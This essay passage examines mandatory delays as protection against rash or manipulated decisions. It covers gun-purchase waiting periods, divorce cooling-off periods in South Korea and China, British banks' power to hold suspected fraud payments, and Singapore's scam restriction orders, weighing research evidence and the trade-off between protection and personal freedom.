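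## Waiting periods and payment holds: guns, divorce and fraud

A mandatory delay, unlike a gambling cap, lets people do what they want in the end, so its value depends on what happens during the wait. Someone who sets out to buy a gun in despair may feel differently a week later without anyone's help, but the victim of a romance fraud may spend that week exchanging messages with the fraudster.

### Waiting for a gun

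As of January 2024, six American states and the District of Columbia made all gun buyers wait, and four more states required a wait for certain guns, such as handguns. The waits ranged from three to 14 days, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. They give buyers time to get over an impulse to shoot themselves or someone else. They also give the police time to check whether the buyer is getting the gun for someone who is barred from owning one.

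Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) compared gun deaths across US states as their waiting-period laws changed from 1970 onwards. They estimated that the laws cut gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* estimates the fall in suicides at 22 to 35 a year for the average state.

A later analysis, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024), found smaller and less certain effects. It estimated that, from the fifth year after a state introduced a waiting period, gun suicides were 2% lower and gun homicides 1% lower than they would otherwise have been. The 95% interval for suicides ran from a 9% fall to a 6% rise, so the earlier estimate could still be roughly right. The interval for homicides ran from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, which excludes a fall of 17%. The analysis also estimated a 5% fall in all gun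 deaths, more than the fall in either suicides or homicides. That mismatch also suggests the estimates are imprecise, because suicides and homicides account for nearly all gun deaths.

The case for gun waiting periods therefore rests mainly on preventing suicide. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a literature review that found "moderate evidence" of fewer gun suicides.

If waiting periods only postponed gun suicides, a delay of a few days would barely change the number in a year. A lasting fall would therefore mean that some people never used the gun they had meant to buy, although some may have attempted suicide in another way. About 90% of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, a higher rate than for other methods, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*. So a delay can save lives even if it doesn't prevent every attempt, but it can't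 help someone who already has a gun at home.

### Waiting for a divorce

South Korea provides more direct evidence that some people change their minds. In 2004 its local courts began to require a wait between filing for divorce and receiving the decree, and the wait later became national law. Lee (2013), in *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce*, used the courts' different adoption dates to separate the policy's effect from national trends, and found that the wait significantly reduced the divorce rate.

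A waiting period could lower the divorce rate simply by postponing divorces. Suppose 1,000 couples divorce every month and a new law makes them wait three months. No divorces become final in the first three months, so the first year's total falls by a quarter even if every couple goes ahead.

Wie and Kim (2015), in *Between Calm and Passion*, provide better evidence. They found that the Korean policy led more couples to cancel their filings and reduced final divorces, without affecting how many couples filed. Couples who were only waiting for the period to end would have had no reason to cancel. Some who cancelled may have filed again years later, so researchers would need to follow the same couples for longer to know how many stayed married.

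Lee (2010), in the preliminary paper *Projection Bias in Divorce*, interprets these reversals as evidence of projection bias, in which angry spouses expect their anger to last. But some spouses may have cancelled under pressure from their partner or family. A wait gives a controlling partner more time to persuade the other to stay, so a cancelled divorce does not always mean that the wait prevented a mistake.

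China later introduced a similar waiting period, and Zhang and Zhang report in *The divorce cooling-off period in China* that registered divorces fell. A Chinese application also lapses unless both spouses return to confirm it, so inertia could account for some of the fall.

### Britain's power to hold a payment

In what banks call "authorised push payment fraud", a criminal persuades the victim to send the money. The bank receives a clear instruction from the right customer, using the right password. The customer may be completely calm, so there may be no emotion that would pass during a delay.

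British banks used to have to make or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 more hours, according to Finextra. Under the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a bank that receives a payment order on Monday has until the end of Tuesday to establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. If it does, it can hold the payment until the end of Friday.

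The grounds must have some factual basis, and an unusual payment is not enough by itself. The bank can use the time only to contact the customer or others, such as the police or the receiving bank, to decide whether to pay. It must tell the customer why it is holding the money, unless the law forbids this, and must send the money as soon as it is satisfied. The bank must cover any late-payment charges or interest the delay causes, but it doesn't have to compensate a customer who misses an investment opportunity.

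This power would not help the homeowner if her roofer were honest but expensive or persuasive. It applies only to sterling payments within the United Kingdom, and not to card payments that the seller initiates.

After the four business days, the bank must pay or refuse under its ordinary rules. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation warned that customers who trust the fraudster may pay through another firm if their bank refuses. The final guidance therefore makes clear that banks are allowed to try to talk customers out of paying by other means.

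### Cover stories, small payments and new accounts

The FCA's *Combating romance fraud* (2025) examined 60 confirmed cases at six banks and payment firms, with losses from £100 to £428,249. In 42% of the cases, victims gave the firm misleading explanations, often under the fraudster's influence. Some said they had met the fraudster in person or known them for years. One produced fabricated documents to justify a payment. Another made 15 international payments worth £190,000 at a branch, saying the money was for a property, and staff did not ask for documents.

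A customer weakens her own protection if she lies to the bank. The fraudster can tell her in advance what the bank will ask and give her a reason to lie, for example by claiming that the bank wants to keep her money. An AI fraudster could also suggest answers while she is on the phone to the bank. A hold gives the bank more time to find the truth, but the fraudster can use that time to improve the story.

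Fraudsters also avoid holds by starting small. Once a bank's systems treat a payee as trusted, they are less likely to flag later payments to that payee. One victim made 403 payments in a year and lost over £72,000, or about £180 a time, and the bank did not detect the pattern. In another case, a victim tried to make five fairly small payments to the same new payee in one day. The bank held the last two for a manual check and prevented further losses.

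A delay on payments to new payees works well against a fraudster who needs the money today, but less well against one who has spent months on the relationship. An early payment of £20 can get the delay out of the way, so the payee no longer counts as new when the fraudster asks for more. Restarting the delay when payments rise sharply would help, as with first-time investments. Some firms in the review temporarily limited a customer's ability to add payees, set daily transfer limits or blocked online banking so that the customer had to phone.

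If one bank obstructs a payment, victims can use another. The FCA found cases in which fraudsters told people to open accounts at particular firms, move their savings there and then send the money on. Other victims lost money through cash withdrawals, card payments and gift cards, which a rule about bank transfers does not cover.

The review looked only at people who had lost money, so it can't show how often banks stop romance fraud. But it includes some late successes. In one, a member of staff sent a customer case studies of romance scams, and in a later call the customer said they had become suspicious. Other staff helped people search online for a supposed partner's photographs. These staff used the delay to give victims information that the fraudster had not supplied. One firm supported a victim with 11 calls over six weeks, which is much longer than any British payment hold.

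### Bank warnings

Warnings on payment screens are much weaker. In a survey by the polling company Opinium for Tunic Pay, which sells fraud-prevention tools, only 33% of British adults said they read fraud warnings before paying, and 32% found them helpful for slowing down, according to The Paypers. Three-quarters thought that delaying payments for up to 72 hours was also ineffective. These are opinions, and the sponsor could gain from doubts about existing methods. A better test would randomly vary the warnings and count the fraudulent and genuine payments that people abandoned.

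In a trial, a general warning given before the conversation began reduced AI persuasion. A bank's warning usually comes at the end, when a fraudster may already have spent months building trust and explaining why the bank will object.

Conversations can be as ineffective as screens if staff follow a script. One firm in the FCA's romance fraud review relied heavily on standard chat messages and missed opportunities in nearly all the cases examined. In another case, a victim told staff he or she planned to send cryptocurrency to a "partner" in the military in Iraq, and showed them screenshots of the conversations. Staff intervened four times without recognising the fraud.

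Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff can call the police to talk to the customer. The scheme prevented £54.7 million of fraudulent branch transfers in 2023, according to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*. But firms told the FCA that even a police visit does not always end the fraudster's influence.

### What British figures can show

The FCA proposed to measure how many held payments banks later completed, how many they identified as fraudulent, and how long the holds lasted. It did not appear to have published these figures by early December 2026. Without them, only the banks and regulators could know how many frauds the power has stopped, how many customers insisted on paying, or how many legitimate payments it has delayed.

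Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) is the nearest substitute, but it assessed a different rule, which began three weeks before the new holds. That rule requires banks to refund most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. It works by making fraud expensive for banks, so it does not depend on what the customer believes. Banks told the researchers that the rule had led them to improve monitoring, hire specialist teams and hold more payments.

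The value of this fraud on Britain's main instant-payment system was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall equivalent to £73 million a year. All banks came under the rule at once, so there was no comparison group, and the new power to hold payments may have contributed to the fall. The researchers also counted only frauds reported within six months, which leaves out many investment frauds because they can take much longer to discover.

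Figures from the industry body UK Finance seem to contradict this. Seers, reporting for Reuters, writes that they show losses rising 19% to £576.4 million in 2025. UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the money leaves the account. A rise in claims closed in 2025 can therefore reflect frauds from 2023.

The five firms that had received the most fraudulent money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Some of this difference could be chance, because unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. But it suggests that banks can reduce fraud substantially by checking the accounts that receive stolen money, even when victims are certain that they are paying someone they love.

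Some fraud moved elsewhere. Annual losses on payments sent abroad, which the refund rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Fraud involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although it had been growing before the rule. Fraudsters also seem to have asked for smaller payments, and more of them. The evaluation puts the rule's net benefit between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year, after allowing for delayed reports and assuming that the rule caused all the growth in international fraud. The true result is probably better, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

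Banks can hardly avoid delaying some genuine payments, because fraud is rare. In the year after the rule began, customers lost about £116 to fraud for every £1 million they sent. Suppose a bank's system caught 80% of that fraud and wrongly held only 0.1% of genuine payments by value. For every £1 million sent, it would stop £93 of fraud and hold £1,000 of genuine payments, or nearly £11 for every £1 of fraud stopped. These error rates are invented, but they show why banks concentrate on the riskiest payments.

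In a survey by the UK Cryptoasset Business Council, an industry group, British banks blocked or delayed about 40% of cryptocurrency transactions, and an estimated 35% of affected customers switched banks (Payment Expert, 2026). The group has an interest in showing that banks are too strict, and its figures do not separate genuine investments from frauds. Frontier Economics found that payment friction had increased in some cases, but with only limited evidence of wider harm to consumers.

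### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore can block a scam victim's payments for months instead of days. In 86% of the scams reported there in the first nine months of 2024, victims transferred the money themselves. Sun (2025) told parliament in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* about a 64-year-old woman whose online fiancé said he was working on an oil rig. She sent him about S$400,000 over two years, although her family and the police tried to convince her that he was a fraud. Neither the police nor her bank then had the legal power to stop her.

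Under the Protection from Scams Act, which took effect in July 2025, the police can order banks to block a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. They must have reason to believe that the person will send money to a scammer, and must consider the order necessary to protect that person. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of 180 days in total. The order is meant to give the police, relatives and counsellors time to convince the victim that it is a scam.

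The police have used the power less than expected. Sun forecast five to ten orders a month, but Shanmugam (2026), in *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, reported only 12 by 15 February 2026. Nine were still in force, two had run for the full 180 days, and the police had lifted one because they judged that the person was no longer at risk. Three completed orders are too few to give a success rate, but the two that ran their full length suggest that six months may not be enough to change some people's minds.

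The orders protect the money in the bank while they last, even if the victim still believes the scammer. They don't cover cryptocurrency exchanges, e-wallets or remittance companies, and they don't stop someone else from paying on the victim's behalf. They also do little for a victim who has already withdrawn her savings. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes victims who deposit cash for scammers or hand it over in person.

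Most interventions in Singapore do not involve an order. The police and their partners estimate that they helped people avoid at least S$127.1 million in losses in the first half of 2026, while scammers took S$410.6 million. If the estimate is right, intervention saved nearly a quarter of what scammers would otherwise have taken. The estimate depends on assumptions about how much people would have sent without intervention.

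### Who can lift the protection

The main practical difference between these measures is whom the fraudster has to persuade.

| Protection | Who can end it early | How a fraudster might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Warning on the payment screen | The customer, immediately | Tell the victim to ignore it |
| British payment hold | The bank, once it is satisfied | Supply a cover story or switch to another firm |
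| Bank's limit on new payees | The bank | Use an existing payee or another bank |
| Singapore restriction order | The police | Ask for cash or cryptocurrency, or wait |
| Account that needs every holder's consent | Nobody alone | Persuade or deceive the other holders |

A customer can override a warning while still under the fraudster's influence, just as a buyer can sign a waiver during the sales pitch. The British hold is stronger because the bank decides, but the bank often relies on what the customer tells it. Police in Singapore can look at other evidence and keep an order in force even if the victim objects.

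Requiring a second person's approval could provide similar protection without involving the police. Every holder of some joint accounts in Singapore must agree to each transaction, and Sun described these accounts as less likely to be emptied by scams. The government wanted to exempt them from restriction orders for that reason, but banks said this would be difficult. There don't seem to be published figures on how much fraud such accounts prevent.

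The second person needs the power to block payments, because advice may not be enough for someone who has ignored family, bank and police. In Sun's example of an alternative to an order, a victim agrees to let a trusted sibling watch their transactions through a joint account, but the sibling can only advise against payments. In Britain, some firms in the FCA's review were reluctant to act on relatives' reports of fraud without the customer's authorisation. Customers could solve this by naming someone in advance who can block large payments but can't spend the money, which would avoid creating an opportunity for theft within the family.

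Fraudsters may try to recruit the second person too. One Singaporean victim, who had lost S$200,000 in a fake investment offered by a woman he met online, tried to borrow more from his parents. The second person should therefore check the story with someone other than the victim or the supposed investment adviser.

### Whose money it is

One objection to blocking payments is that adults may spend their own money as they like, even foolishly. Stopping a payment that rests on a lie is soft paternalism in Feinberg's sense, but the bank or the police must be right that the payer was deceived. An unusual relationship with someone abroad may be genuine, and in that case an order that blocks all payments does a great deal of harm.

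Singapore's government offered several safeguards in reply. The police must first try other ways of protecting the person, and the orders have a time limit. People can apply for money for living expenses, and ten of the first 12 did so successfully. They can also appeal to the Commissioner of Police, who has the final word but also heads the force that made the decision. Banks said they would need major system changes to allow routine bill payments automatically, so the government decided not to make this a priority, and people under an order must ask the police for money to pay these bills.

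About 90% of those who answered the government's consultation supported the proposals, although people who had seen a relative lose money were probably more likely to respond. Poa (2025), in *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, supported the law but wanted people to be able to opt out by applying in person, waiting 30 days and attending compulsory counselling. These conditions would prevent a scammer from persuading someone to give up the protection in one phone call. They would help less against a scammer who had spent two years pretending to be the victim's fiancé, unless people could opt out only before the police suspected a scam.

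Sun replied that the time limit already respects personal responsibility. An order must end after 180 days, even if the victim still intends to pay. The limit is a compromise between freedom and protection, but a scammer could wait for the order to end.

Acting against the scammer's account instead restricts the victim less. Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, proposed letting the police disable an account for 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more, if they suspect it has been or will be used for a scam. The victim could still spend her money on anything else, and nobody would first have to convince her that she was being scammed. But the police could act on weaker evidence than existing law requires, so they might also cut off innocent account holders.
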